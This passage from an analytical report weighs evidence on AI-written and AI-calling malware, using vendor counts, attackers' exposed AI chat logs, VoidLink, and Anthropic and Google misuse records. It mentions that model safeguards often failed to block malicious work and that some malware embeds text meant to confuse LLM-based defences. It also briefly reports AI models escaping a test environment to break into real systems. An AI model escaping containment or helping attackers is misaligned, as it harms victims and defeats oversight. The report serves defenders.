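- A fake Dropbox installer delivers a backdoor called Oyster. McBroom writes that attackers use AI to produce this sort of code quickly, but gives no evidence from the file itself.
- A copy of the infostealer Rhadamanthys arrived at the end of a chain of programs in which AI had played a part.
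- A file posing as part of a Chinese antivirus product made it into the set because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-branded bait.

The 12 files include one family with good evidence of AI authorship, and McBroom doesn't describe any of them as calling a model. This is fewer than the headline suggests, but 12 files doesn't mean 12 attacks. Recipe Lister alone appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. It would be far more important than FunkSec in a count by organisation, even though it is only one of the 12 files.

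McBroom found no concentration in any industry, which is some evidence against the claim that AI-made malware mainly threatens hospitals, energy grids and banks. But with only five families, a modest preference for one sector could easily go unnoticed.

Unit 42's 3% also isn't AI's share of all malware, because Unit 42 collected only files with a known link to AI. Suppose Palo Alto's customers encountered a million malicious files in those months, and AI had helped to write 100,000 of them without leaving a trace. None of those 100,000 would be among the 405 samples, so the result would still be 12 out of 405, the same as if AI had written no malware outside the samples.

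To estimate the share of malware that is AI-made, Unit 42 would have to take a random sample of the malware on customers' machines and work out who or what wrote each file. Analysts usually can't tell from a finished program who or what wrote it.

### An automatic search for traces

Arctic Wolf counted many more files, 22,331, because it used signatures instead of a hand-picked collection. The two signatures that detect emojis in code account for 39% of the matches. Another 18% come from a signature for LLM-written Python inside packaged Windows programs, and 5% from one for scripts with more comments than code.

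Arctic Wolf doesn't say how often its signatures flag human-written malware, and the signatures miss AI-written programs that have lost the traces they detect. The true number of AI-written programs in the malware collections it searched could therefore be lower or higher than 22,331.

Arctic Wolf also doesn't say how many of the files attackers used. Its analysts examined 92 scripts by hand, chosen for variety. Some files in the wider set could never have worked. Several try to load the password-stealing tool Mimikatz as if it were a Python library, which it isn't, so they stop before doing any harm. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks. The rest may include files used in successful attacks by unidentified attackers.

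The monthly figures are more informative about growth. Arctic Wolf emphasises a jump from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which it connects with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January. But the count includes no months before the release for comparison, and Arctic Wolf may not have covered all of February.

After the jump, the numbers stayed fairly level, totaling 11,204 for March to August 2025 and 10,547 for September 2025 to February 2026, a fall of 6%. Arctic Wolf warns that some files are missing from the monthly figures. Attackers may also have learned to remove the traces. Still, these figures don't show steady monthly growth in AI-written malware.

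### Attacks by groups that use AI

CrowdStrike reported in February 2026 that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Its chapter on AI doesn't define the term, but comes closest in the sentence before the figure, which mentions threat actors that have "integrated AI into their operations". A group seems to qualify once CrowdStrike knows that it uses AI for something.

Not all the uses of AI in CrowdStrike's chapter involve malware. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group, gets its members hired by foreign companies under false identities. It uses AI to create the identities, manage its many accounts and do the programming work its members were hired to do. RENAISSANCE SPIDER, a criminal group, used AI to translate its ClickFix pages into Ukrainian. The chapter also includes political disinformation.

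The 89% figure is a rise in attacks, but CrowdStrike seems to count any attack by a group known to use AI. A break-in by PUNK SPIDER, which has used AI-generated scripts, would apparently count even if the group didn't use AI in that attack. One attack may also involve dozens of malicious files or none. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, up from 79% in 2024 and 51% in 2020. Intruders increasingly log in with stolen passwords and use the victim's own software.

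The figure could also rise because more groups start to use AI, even if each attacks about as often as before. Suppose five groups used AI in 2024 and carried out 20 attacks each, for a total of 100. In 2025, nine groups used AI and carried out 21 each, for a total of 189. Attacks by groups that use AI rose 89%, although each group was only 5% more active.

CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it used the same list of groups for both years. It says most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, so newly counted groups probably don't account for the whole rise. But it gives no comparable figure for groups that don't use AI, and some AI-using groups may have been growing for other reasons. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a large group, doubled its activity in 2025 and could account for much of the increase.

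News coverage blurred the distinction between attackers and attacks. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, opened by saying that the number of "AI-enabled cyber-attacks" had nearly doubled, which describes the attacks rather than the attackers as AI-enabled. The change is smaller than the one Brandsit made to Elastic's figures, but it also suggests that someone had checked each attack for AI.

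### Malware that calls a model

Malware that calls an AI model while it runs should be easier to count than malware written with AI. ESET (2026), in its 8 July report on the first half of the year, describes the first kind as still rare. The main example is PromptSpy, the first known Android malware to use generative AI while it runs. It uses Google's Gemini to interpret what is on the phone's screen, so it can operate on devices with different layouts. ESET thinks the safeguards built into LLMs are probably slowing the spread of such malware.

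ESET also analysed nearly 900,000 "skills", small add-ons for AI agents, and found that thousands of them, roughly 1% at most, were malicious. A malicious skill attacks people who use AI agents, but a person could have written it, so these skills shouldn't be counted as AI-made malware.

Arctic Wolf's figures look higher, with code for calling a model in about 8% of its files, or nearly 1,800. But the files come from malware collections, where experiments and real attacks count equally. Arctic Wolf also describes most of this use as primitive, such as having the model invent names or messages.

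One real attack that used AI had many victims. In August 2025, an unknown attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, to a public library from which programmers download code. The malicious code used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login details and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike helped more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

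ESET and CrowdStrike can both be right, because a single program can reach many victims. Unit 42's records end two months before the Nx attack, so they couldn't include it.

### A few examples in many reports

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) said in a release of 30 July that LLMs can generate "substantial portions of malicious software", from the first outline of the code to working modules. Kaspersky doesn't say how many malware samples LLMs have written.

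The release's two examples are FunkSec and a 2025 campaign by RevengeHotels, in which attackers used LLMs to write parts of the code that infects a computer and downloads further malware. The release also gives precise figures, such as 5.7 million blocked attacks in South Africa, but they cover online threats in general. The South African article *AI advances malware threat* (Gadget, 24 August 2026) puts the passages on AI first and these figures further down, where a reader could easily mistake them for a measure of AI's effect.

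Unit 42, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and xorlab all mention FunkSec. LameHug and PromptSpy also appear in more than one company's reports. The number of reports about AI-made malware is therefore a poor guide to the number of cases. Researchers may keep returning to the same examples because there are few others, or because the developers in these cases left clearer evidence than most.

Malware disguised as AI services is easier to count than AI-written malware because the brand is visible. In another release, Kaspersky (2026) reported more than 92,000 attacks with such malware in 2026. This is the largest number of attacks that any of these companies connects with AI, but it isn't evidence that AI wrote any of the malware.

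Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) rates how advanced attackers' use of AI is. The company, which sells information about cyber threats, places most of the AI-enabled malware it saw in the bottom three levels of its scale, called experimentation, adoption and optimisation. At these levels, AI helps with particular tasks but doesn't run the attack. The scale doesn't measure how many attackers use AI.

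Recorded Future's list of common malware is more useful for judging how much has changed. AsyncRAT, Cobalt Strike, XWorm, Stealc and Remcos were among the ten most frequently submitted families in the first half of both 2025 and 2026. If new AI-written programs had replaced older malware on a large scale, these families should have dropped off the list. But the list doesn't show who wrote the loaders that delivered them. For example, the early script with French comments, which an LLM probably wrote, delivered AsyncRAT.

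According to xorlab, VirusTotal's Vicente Diaz reported in 2024 that an analysis of 860,000 samples had found no evidence of *sophisticated* AI-generated malware. That doesn't rule out simple AI-generated loaders of the kind Elastic suspects, even in large numbers.

### The total amount of malware

If AI makes malware much easier to produce, we might expect the total to grow quickly. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company found an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. That is an increase of roughly 33,000 files a day.

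AV-TEST's numbers have been steadier. *Windows*, a German trade article that B2B Cyber Security published around January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, uses the institute's data to put new malware at 7 to 10 million samples a month. At the end of 2025, xorlab put it at roughly 7 million a month from the same source, with no sign of a surge. The earlier figure covers only Windows, and xorlab doesn't say whether the later one does, but the two don't suggest rapid growth over those three years.

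AV-TEST states on its website that it registers over 450,000 new programs a day, or about 13.5 million a month, which is nearly twice xorlab's figure. The daily number includes "potentially unwanted applications", such as programs that fill a computer with advertisements, which may explain part of the gap. The page is also undated, so the two figures may cover different periods.

Other companies' totals change much more. WatchGuard, which sells firewalls and other security products, reported that unique malware rose 171% in a single quarter and detections by its machine-learning product rose 323%. Every total counts only the files that a company's software recognises, so it depends on the software and the customers as well as the attackers.

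Kaspersky's total rose by only 7%, which is good evidence against Brandsit's statement that AI had nearly doubled the number of malicious programs on Windows. Kaspersky calls Windows the main target of attacks, so a near doubling there should have raised the total by far more, unless the number of human-written programs had fallen sharply at the same time, and there is no sign of that.

A steady number of malicious files doesn't show that AI-written malware is rare. If attackers who used to write their own loaders now ask an LLM to do it, AI's share grows while the number of files stays the same. The mix of malware can also change a lot while the total grows slowly. In the year when Kaspersky's count of all malicious files rose by 7%, its detections of password stealers rose by 59% and of spyware by 51%. Kaspersky attributes these increases to attackers' interest in stolen passwords and doesn't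 mention AI.

Even many new malware authors might barely affect the total number of samples. Criminals have long used automatic tools to turn one program into thousands of slightly different files, each of which counts as a new sample. If 10,000 beginners used chatbots to produce 20 malicious files each per month, they would add 200,000 files, less than 3% of the 7 million that AV-TEST counts monthly. An ordinary change in how one large criminal group packs its files could hide an increase of that size.

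A rising total would be just as hard to interpret. If AI had written all 33,000 of Kaspersky's additional files, they would be 6% to 7% of the daily total. The true share could be higher if AI also replaced human work on other files, or close to zero if the additional files came from automatic tools.

### The counts side by side

| Source | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBroom | AI-linked samples that appeared on customers' computers | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 of 405 |
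| Arctic Wolf | files in malware collections with traces of AI | February 2025 to February 2026 | 22,331 |
| CrowdStrike | attacks by groups that use AI | 2025, compared with 2024 | up 89% |
| ESET | AI-calling malware, without a number | first half of 2026 | "still rare" |
| Kaspersky | attacks with malware disguised as AI services | 2026 | more than 92,000 |
| Kaspersky | malicious files of every kind | November 2024 to October 2025 | 500,000 a day, up 7% |
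| xorlab, from AV-TEST's data | new malware samples of every kind | late 2025 | about 7 million a month, steady |

These results don't contradict one another, because they measure different things. CrowdStrike's count includes North Korean programmers who use false names and AI-generated photographs, which doesn't create a file for Unit 42 to find. Arctic Wolf's count may include a broken script written by a chatbot that a teenager uploaded to VirusTotal, even though nobody was attacked. Elastic's 15.5% for generic malware is another separate measurement.

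The two counts of AI-linked files differ mainly because Unit 42 looked for particular files on customers' computers, while Arctic Wolf looked for traces of AI in whatever people had uploaded. Both counts are also consistent with a flat total of new malware samples. Arctic Wolf's highest monthly count was 2,454 files, in August 2025. Ten times as many would still have been less than half a percent of the roughly 7 million new samples AV-TEST records in a month.

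## What does AI change for the people who make malware?

AI speeds up the work of malware makers at every skill level, but what they achieve with it still depends heavily on what they already know. Beginners can get malware that runs, but they often can't fix or improve it. People who know part of the job can have AI do the rest, and at least one capable developer seems to have used it to do the work of a team.

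Elastic's explanation for the rise in generic malware rests mostly on the assumption that AI has made it easier for beginners to become attackers. The best way to test this is to look at people who left behind chats, plans or account records, because these show what the AI did and what the person did.

### Chat logs from attackers' machines

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), published by Cisco Talos on 4 August 2026, examines how attackers use AI. It analyses logs that AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor left on attackers' computers. The attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake, Biasini told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

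Some of the attackers had a model write malware. Others used AI to expand criminal operations, for example with a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency. Many searched for security weaknesses, either to exploit them or to claim the bounties companies pay for reporting them. Talos couldn't always tell which of these people were criminals and which were legitimate testers. The models' safeguards often failed to stop malicious work.

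A French-speaking attacker with moderate skills used AI to turn published research on React2Shell, a critical flaw in software that runs websites, into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. The target list contained 9,180 servers, and the attacker's files hold data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%. Such a low success rate matters little when software does the searching, though it would discourage somebody working by hand.

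Talos rates this attacker as a novice-to-intermediate programmer who was better at running attacks than at writing the tools for them. The code had duplicated parts, and some features didn't work as advertised. Talos found the attacker's standing instructions to the AI but no chats, so the attacker's work is harder to tell apart from the AI's here than in other cases.

A Portuguese-speaking tester achieved less. Over 64 sessions, AI carried out more than 500 actions for the tester, such as running scans and fixing programs that had failed. The tester repeatedly asked how to run the code that AI had written. AI also wrote a password-guessing program and ran it against a website, where it tried about 1.9 million passwords without logging in. Some of the work may have been legitimate consultancy.

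AI also leaves its users with code to maintain. One person, who knew a lot about bulk email but little about programming, had AI build and run a system for mailing tens of millions of addresses. The feature that proves where a message came from was broken for the whole recorded period, and Gmail began to limit the mail. A substantial share of the sessions went to repairing faults that the AI's own earlier changes had caused. The owner knew enough about email to notice when the delivery statistics were impossible, but a beginner with a malfunctioning loader would lack the expertise to notice the problem.

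The logs also include a crime in which AI played a small part. A Turkish-speaking attacker broke into file-sharing programs that had weak or default passwords, and had as many as 582 computers mining cryptocurrency at once. The attacker used AI to maintain servers and fix faults, but Talos found no evidence in the chats that AI helped create the mining tools.

The most capable users had AI run whole operations. Hephaestus, a type of toolkit that also has legitimate uses in security testing, can carry out an attack without a human operator, from the first research on a victim to lasting access. Its operators ran campaigns over several months and broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

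Skill made a difference even when two people used AI for the same task. One apparently legitimate bounty hunter gave the model a clear list of what to test and what to leave alone, and got more than 40 documented findings. Another user asked for critical flaws of every kind at once and grew frustrated with the results. Biasini concludes that unskilled users can build malicious projects that technically work, but that these projects have limited functions and are unlikely to improve.

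These cases are a poor sample of attackers in general. Talos could study only people who had left their files exposed, and careful experts are less likely to do that, so the logs may understate what experts achieve. Talos also judged people's skill partly from the same files that show their results, so someone whose project failed may look less skilled than they were. Questions such as how to run a program are better evidence of skill, because they show what a person knows whether or not the project succeeds.

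### VoidLink

VoidLink is the clearest example of what AI can do for a skilled malware developer. It is a framework for attacking Linux servers, especially in the cloud, with a base program to which an attacker can add modules for particular tasks. Check Point Research found the first samples in December 2025 and at first thought VoidLink was the work of several developers who were proficient in many programming languages and knew operating systems deeply.

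In *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, Check Point Research revised its view that a team had written the malware. It now believes AI wrote almost all of the code, probably under a single developer's direction.

Check Point changed its mind because the developer had left a folder open on a server. The folder contained source code and files from TRAE, an AI coding tool, including a Chinese-language summary of the developer's first instructions. It also contained detailed work plans for three teams, with schedules and coding rules. The plans had the uniform structure and thoroughness typical of an LLM, and the finished code followed the rules so closely that Check Point had little doubt about its origin.

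Check Point then gave the plans to a model in the same coding tool, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. This doesn't prove that a model wrote the original, since a human team could have followed the same plans. But they would have needed much longer than the dates on the files allow.

The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025. According to a test report from 4 December, one week later, the project had more than 88,000 lines of code, or about 12,500 a day. VoidLink was working by then, and somebody had uploaded a compiled copy to VirusTotal, so there is evidence that it existed at that date apart from the developer's own files.

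It seems safe to conclude that one person produced in about a week something that specialists mistook for the work of an expert team. The 30-week schedule in the plans is not a reliable baseline for how much AI sped up the work, because a model wrote it and there is no reason to think its estimate was realistic. The number of lines is also a poor measure of quality, and the developer probably started from a small existing program, although Check Point thinks the model rewrote all of it.

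That mistake matters for other investigations because analysts often infer an attacker's resources from the quality of the code. VoidLink shows that good code no longer requires a large group. Check Point asks how many other advanced frameworks were built with AI's help but show no trace of it.

In its digest of AI threats for January and February 2026, Check Point Research attributes VoidLink's success to its developer's deep knowledge of security and disciplined way of working with AI, so VoidLink isn't evidence that beginners can now make advanced malware. Most people who discuss AI on criminal forums don't work this way, and their efforts remain fairly unsophisticated. The more capable people leave fewer traces, as with the Talos logs.

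### What AI companies see in their records

AI companies can study far more users than Talos could. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included accounts with enough detail to match the activity to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue.

Of the 832 banned accounts, 560 (67%) used AI to develop malware, which was among the most common uses. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Most users therefore wanted help preparing an attack rather than carrying it out. By contrast, according to Geller, researchers had generally found before late 2025 that hackers used AI more to improve phishing messages than to make malware. Data on banned accounts can't show which use is more common overall,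 because people who only wanted a convincing email are probably harder to catch.

Malware development also became slightly less prominent during the year. From the first half to the second, activity classed as developing tools fell by 12%, while searching for user accounts on a network, which usually requires having already broken in, rose by 8.9%. More people with low or moderate skills used AI during live attacks.

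Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain some of this increase.

Surprisingly, users' technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the differences in the rest. This seems to contradict Talos's finding that skill largely determines what people achieve with AI.

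The two findings are compatible because they are about different things. Anthropic's score shows how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a beginner who got a model to write working malware could score highly without infecting anyone. Talos looked at what people had managed to do. AI may therefore give beginners dangerous help that they can't put to much use.

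The account with the highest possible score belonged to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It had Claude carry out large parts of the attacks and make decisions along the way. Its tools included open-source security testing programs, so the main change was that Claude was operating them.

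Google has similar records for its Gemini models. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a 5 November report from the company's threat intelligence group, describes an Iranian state-backed group that had relied on public tools and was starting to develop its own malware. The group used Gemini for research and asked for help with a script that contained its server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Another group, probably linked to China, used Gemini to find its way around cloud systems it didn't know well. In both cases AI helped experienced attackers do something new to them.

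By February 2026, Google still hadn't seen state-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities", according to its next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The groups were using AI to work faster on reconnaissance, deception and malware development.

Google's May 2026 edition describes a more significant case, in which criminals planning a mass attack had a program that exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google has high confidence that they used AI to find and exploit the flaw, which let an attacker with a valid password skip the second login step in a popular administration tool. Google alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack. Unlike with the banned accounts, Google inferred the use of AI from the program's style, including a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is weaker evidence than a chat log. The same report describes a North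 Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check programs that exploit them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

### Malware that calls a model

Malware can also use AI while it runs. Google's November 2025 report described five malware families with AI features, and later editions added more. Unit 42's *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* examined two other programs in March 2026. The table lists the ones that call a model.

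| Program | What the AI call is for | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | commands for collecting documents and system details | used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | finding more passwords and keys on the victim's computer | used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | new versions of the program's own code | experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | scripts for searching, stealing and encrypting files | university project |
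| HONESTCUE | code that fetches and starts other malware | probably still in testing |
| PROMPTSPY | choosing where to tap on a phone's screen | working program |
| Infostealer studied by Unit 42 | names of techniques, a short delay and a cover message | AI features mostly without effect |
| Dropper studied by Unit 42 | deciding whether a computer is safe to infect | working program |

FRUITSHELL, the fifth family in Google's 2025 report, contains text meant to confuse security products that use LLMs. It doesn't need to call a model itself.

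PROMPTSTEAL is Google's name for LAMEHUG, the malware linked to FANCY BEAR. Google identified it in attacks on Ukraine in June 2025, the first time Google had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. The program gets a few Windows commands from the LLM and runs them without checking them. Malware authors have long written such commands directly into their programs, which avoids both the need to connect to a model and the risk that it returns the wrong commands. The theft didn't require AI, though leaving the commands out of the file may make it harder to recognise.

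PROMPTFLUX was more ambitious. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour so that signatures would stop matching it. But in the code that Google examined, the developer had disabled the function for updating the program, and the malware couldn't yet compromise a computer or a network.

The HONESTCUE malware uses Gemini to write code that essentially does the job of a loader, a program that installs or runs other malware. An ordinary loader can do this without calling Gemini, so the call is probably meant to avoid detection. Google suspects that a single developer or small group with modest technical skills is behind HONESTCUE.

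QUIETVAULT and PROMPTSPY use AI for tasks that are hard to do with fixed instructions. QUIETVAULT steals access keys for two services that programmers use to store and share code, then uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. People keep passwords in all sorts of files under all sorts of names, and a model may recognise one that a fixed search would miss. The attack on users of Nx in August 2025 worked in much the same way.

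PROMPTSPY has a similar advantage, because its model can handle different screen layouts. ESET, which discovered this Android malware, described how it uses the model to keep itself running. Google later found that the malware's operators can also give the model other goals, so they could use the same feature to interact with the phone in many ways.

The infostealer that Unit 42 examined is at the opposite extreme. It collects browser cookies and other data as intended, and makes four kinds of request to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. In two of them, it requests the name of a technique for hiding the malware or its communications, but it only logs the answer and never applies the technique. In the third, it requests a waiting time between one and five seconds, which has no practical benefit. In the fourth, it requests a harmless-sounding message to accompany the stolen data, which it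 sends with a label showing that an LLM was involved.

None of this helps the attacker, and the extra traffic makes the program easier to notice. The program nevertheless writes in its log that the AI integration is "100% operational". Unit 42 calls the result "AI theater". The developer may only have been testing the malware, since by default it sends the stolen data to an address on the same computer. A researcher would be right to count this program as malware that calls AI, even though its AI features made it slightly worse.

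The AI call does affect what happens in the dropper, a program that installs other malware. The dropper sends GPT-4 a description of the computer and uses the reply to decide whether it is safe to proceed. In one recorded run, the reply was not to proceed because a monitoring program was present, and the dropper waited. Malware usually makes this decision with a built-in list of programs to avoid, which is faster and doesn't depend on an outside service. With a model, defenders have no such list to show them what the attacker is worried about. The dropper installs Sliver, an existing open-source tool that has no AI in it, although it is labeled AI-powered in the log.

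Unit 42 couldn't establish whether AI had written either program. It also knew of no malware in real use that carried its own model and made decisions on the victim's computer without outside help.

### Faster work or new abilities?

Researchers disagree about how much this changes. Some think AI mainly speeds up familiar work. McBroom accepts that AI makes malware easier to create but argues that it hasn't yet solved the separate problem of getting malware to work against a defended network. The cryptomining case supports this, since the attacker got in through weak passwords. So does PROMPTSTEAL, whose commands anyone could have written in advance.

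Beginners could also start cheaply before LLMs by renting an infostealer, a finished product whose developer handles the programming. If they ask a chatbot for one instead, they get a first version that they have to test and repair. Renting may still be the better choice for ordinary crimes such as stealing browser passwords.

Criminals now sell access to AI in much the same way. In 2025, Google found a maturing market, with free versions, paid subscriptions and advertising much like that of legitimate software. Sellers advertised almost every notable product as a help with phishing, and some as able to write malware. In February 2026, Google reported that one service, Xanthorox, was advertised as an independent model but relied on commercial ones.

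The other view is that AI gives newcomers new abilities and makes experts more capable. Sophos, a British security company, argues that AI lowers the "capability floor" and so increases the number of people who can mount an attack. Google seems to have moved towards this position during 2026. It had seen no breakthroughs among state-backed groups seven months before its September report, which Townsend (2026) covered in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

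Kits contain what many buyers want, so they are less useful to someone who needs a tool for a newly published flaw or a copy of one particular app. The French-speaking attacker needed a tool for a new flaw. A Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos logs had a complete rebuild of a victim's app that sent cryptocurrency wallet traffic to the attacker's own server. AI probably makes the most difference in such cases, where the alternative is to hire a programmer or give up.

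Nobody knows how these people would have fared without AI. The French-speaking attacker might have found a ready-made tool for React2Shell a few weeks later, or might never have managed the attack. Researchers could get a better answer by giving beginners of similar ability the same task on an isolated network, some with an LLM and some with only the kits and public tools available to criminals. Of these cases, Hutchins's attempt to make malware while posing as a novice comes closest to such a test, but it involved only one person, an expert, and had no comparison group.

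For simple malware, the evidence favours the first view. AI is one more cheap way to start, alongside kits and leaked code, and beginners who choose it often get stuck. For custom tools, the second view is stronger. The largest documented gains went to people who already had considerable skill, and VoidLink's developer is the best example.

This evidence only partly supports Elastic's explanation. Beginners can certainly get a simple loader from an LLM, and Anthropic's 560 accounts show that many people have tried to make malware with one. But these records don't show how many of the resulting programs reached a victim, let alone one of Elastic's customers. Much of the strongest evidence is also too recent to explain Elastic's data, which end in July 2025, four months before work on VoidLink began. The first half of Anthropic's study does overlap with those data, but two thirds of the accounts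 in that half had a low risk score.

The advantage of skilled users may also shrink as models do more of the work themselves. Biasini points to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during a security evaluation with relaxed safeguards, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. The models found and combined the necessary weaknesses on their own. Google's November 2026 edition describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that act autonomously. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system attacked flaws without human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the system mainly endangered organisations that hadn't installed them.

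## Does AI-written malware get past existing defences?

AI-written malware often gets past the first check but seldom past all of them, as far as anyone has measured. New malware has no signature yet, whoever wrote it, so a scanner that only compares files with known malware can miss it. But the program still has to start, reach the victim's files and contact the attacker, and security products monitor those actions. There seems to be no published test that compares how AI-written malware and equally new human-written malware fare against complete security products, so we don't know whether AI authorship makes a difference.

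### One loader, three checks

If an LLM had written the loader in the fake video editor last night, signature matching would probably miss it unless the model had reproduced code from older malware. The same would be true if a person had written it last night.

AI-written programs can have more in common than they appear to. In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had a commercial model repeatedly write a data-stealing program, sometimes with instructions to make each version different. The versions varied widely, but a single signature matched all of them. A defender would need to obtain some of the versions before writing such a signature. The versions also all came from one set of instructions, so loaders that unconnected people request from different models may share much less.

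If the file is unfamiliar, the product may send a copy to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the program and records what it does. Fetching another program there should expose the loader. But a program may do very little in a sandbox that lacks something it needs from the victim's computer. Saha and Shukla (2025), in *MalGEN*, ran AI-written malware in a sandbox and saw little contact with outside servers, probably because the sandbox had no network connection. Sandbox analysis also takes time, and the employee may open the file before it finishes unless the product holds the file back.

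Behaviour monitoring takes over once the loader runs on the employee's machine. It can miss actions that resemble ordinary work, since real installers also download files and start other programs. Stricter rules catch more malware but interrupt more legitimate software. Behaviour monitoring also acts late. *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026), from the Polish testing organisation AVLab, notes that some products react only when malware tries to contact its server. In one case, Avast's product took more than 97 seconds to deal with a sample completely, and an infostealer could send off a browser's saved passwords in less time.

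Recipe Lister, the fake recipe app in Unit 42's study, shows how one check can catch what another misses. According to McBroom, the installer looked legitimate at first because it carried a certificate naming a company as its publisher. Palo Alto's software then detected that this publisher was rare on the organisation's computers and that the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. The sandbox then identified the file as malware, which triggered the block. McBroom calls the publisher's rarity and the appearance of the contents behavioural clues, but a product can detect both without running the file.

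### Does new code behave like old malware?

Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*. They trained four small open models on malicious PowerShell scripts and had them write new scripts from descriptions of other malicious scripts. They then ran each new script and its original in identical virtual machines and recorded which of 198 behaviour rules from a public collection each one set off.

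The text of the new scripts often differed from the originals, but their behaviour was mostly similar. With the best model, 48.4% of the scripts set off exactly the same rules as their originals. The median overlap, meaning the rules set off by both scripts as a share of those set off by either, was 84.5%.

Some of this similarity comes from the study's design. The models worked from step-by-step descriptions of the originals, and nearly half the test set consisted of single-line commands, which leave little room for variation. Pianese and colleagues also left out 24 of the 236 originals, about 10%, because they had set off no behaviour rules, so the rules also missed malware that had nothing to do with AI. The researchers had switched off the security products on the test machines, so the results show which actions a product could have noticed, but not whether it would have stopped them.

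Saha and Shukla's results are less reassuring. They had eight small models write malware for 120 attack descriptions and obtained 977 executable programs. They then trained seven classifiers to recognise malware by the short sequences of requests a program makes to the operating system. The classifiers were right 85% to 94% of the time on ordinary files, but only 65% to 78% on the AI-written programs.

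The two results are compatible. A rule can look for one suspicious action, such as reading saved passwords, and still work when the surrounding code changes. A classifier that has learned typical sequences may do worse when a program performs the same actions in an unusual order, which is how Saha and Shukla explain the drop. But they didn't test new human-written malware, which might also differ from the training data. They also used standard research models, while a commercial product combines several methods.

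### What Arctic Wolf's 39% measures

Arctic Wolf has the largest collection of AI-related files with detection results. It picked out the 22,331 files using signatures that match traces of AI, including emojis, heavy commenting, numbered steps and references from a chatbot's web search.

When Arctic Wolf collected the files, signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of them, or about 8,700. Another 16%, or about 3,600 files, had 40 or more detections, and the remaining 45% had between 1 and 39. About 7% of all the files contained an access key for an LLM, and 8% contained code for calling one.

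Arctic Wolf thinks the 39% miss rate suggests "active evasion or novel construction". That may be true of many of the files, but most human-written malware is also unknown to signature scanners at first, and the study has no comparison group of ordinary new malware. The miss rate therefore can't be attributed to AI. If the same products had also missed 39% of new malware without traces of AI, the AI-related files would be no harder to detect.

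It is also unclear how many of the 8,700 undetected files were malicious. Arctic Wolf examined only 92 scripts by hand and doesn't explain how it confirmed that the rest were malicious. People also upload harmless files to malware collections, and a harmless script with emojis in its messages could match a signature for AI traces. Other files were too broken to run, so failing to detect them put nobody at risk.

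Figures for malware in general vary too much to stand in for a comparison group. WatchGuard's *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026) reports that 23% of the malware it detected got past signatures. Quinn's *Zero-Day Malware Attacks Hit Record High* cites a WatchGuard figure of nearly 90% for brand-new threats in the second quarter of 2025, apparently among malware that arrived over encrypted connections. Arctic Wolf's 39% is between the two. WatchGuard also counts only malware that it eventually detected, whereas Arctic Wolf's 39% counts files that no scanner had flagged.

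Arctic Wolf could make a fair comparison by pairing each AI-related file with one of the same type that appeared in the same week and had no traces of AI. It would have to confirm that both were malicious, then scan them immediately and again a month later. The second scan would show whether antivirus companies take longer to start detecting AI-written files.

Saha and Shukla found that 45.71% of their AI-written programs got past every antivirus engine on VirusTotal, but they also didn't submit new human-written programs for comparison. They describe VirusTotal's results as mainly signature-based, so this figure is weak evidence of how well behaviour monitoring would detect the programs.

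*LLMalMorph* (2025) used an LLM to produce 618 altered versions of ten known malware programs. Detection rates typically fell by 10% to 15% compared with the originals, and by 31% for one simple program. In the four programs checked for this, at least 66% of the versions that evaded detection still worked as intended. The experiment shows that altering known malware with an LLM can make it somewhat harder to detect, but not whether a human programmer would have achieved more or less with the same effort.

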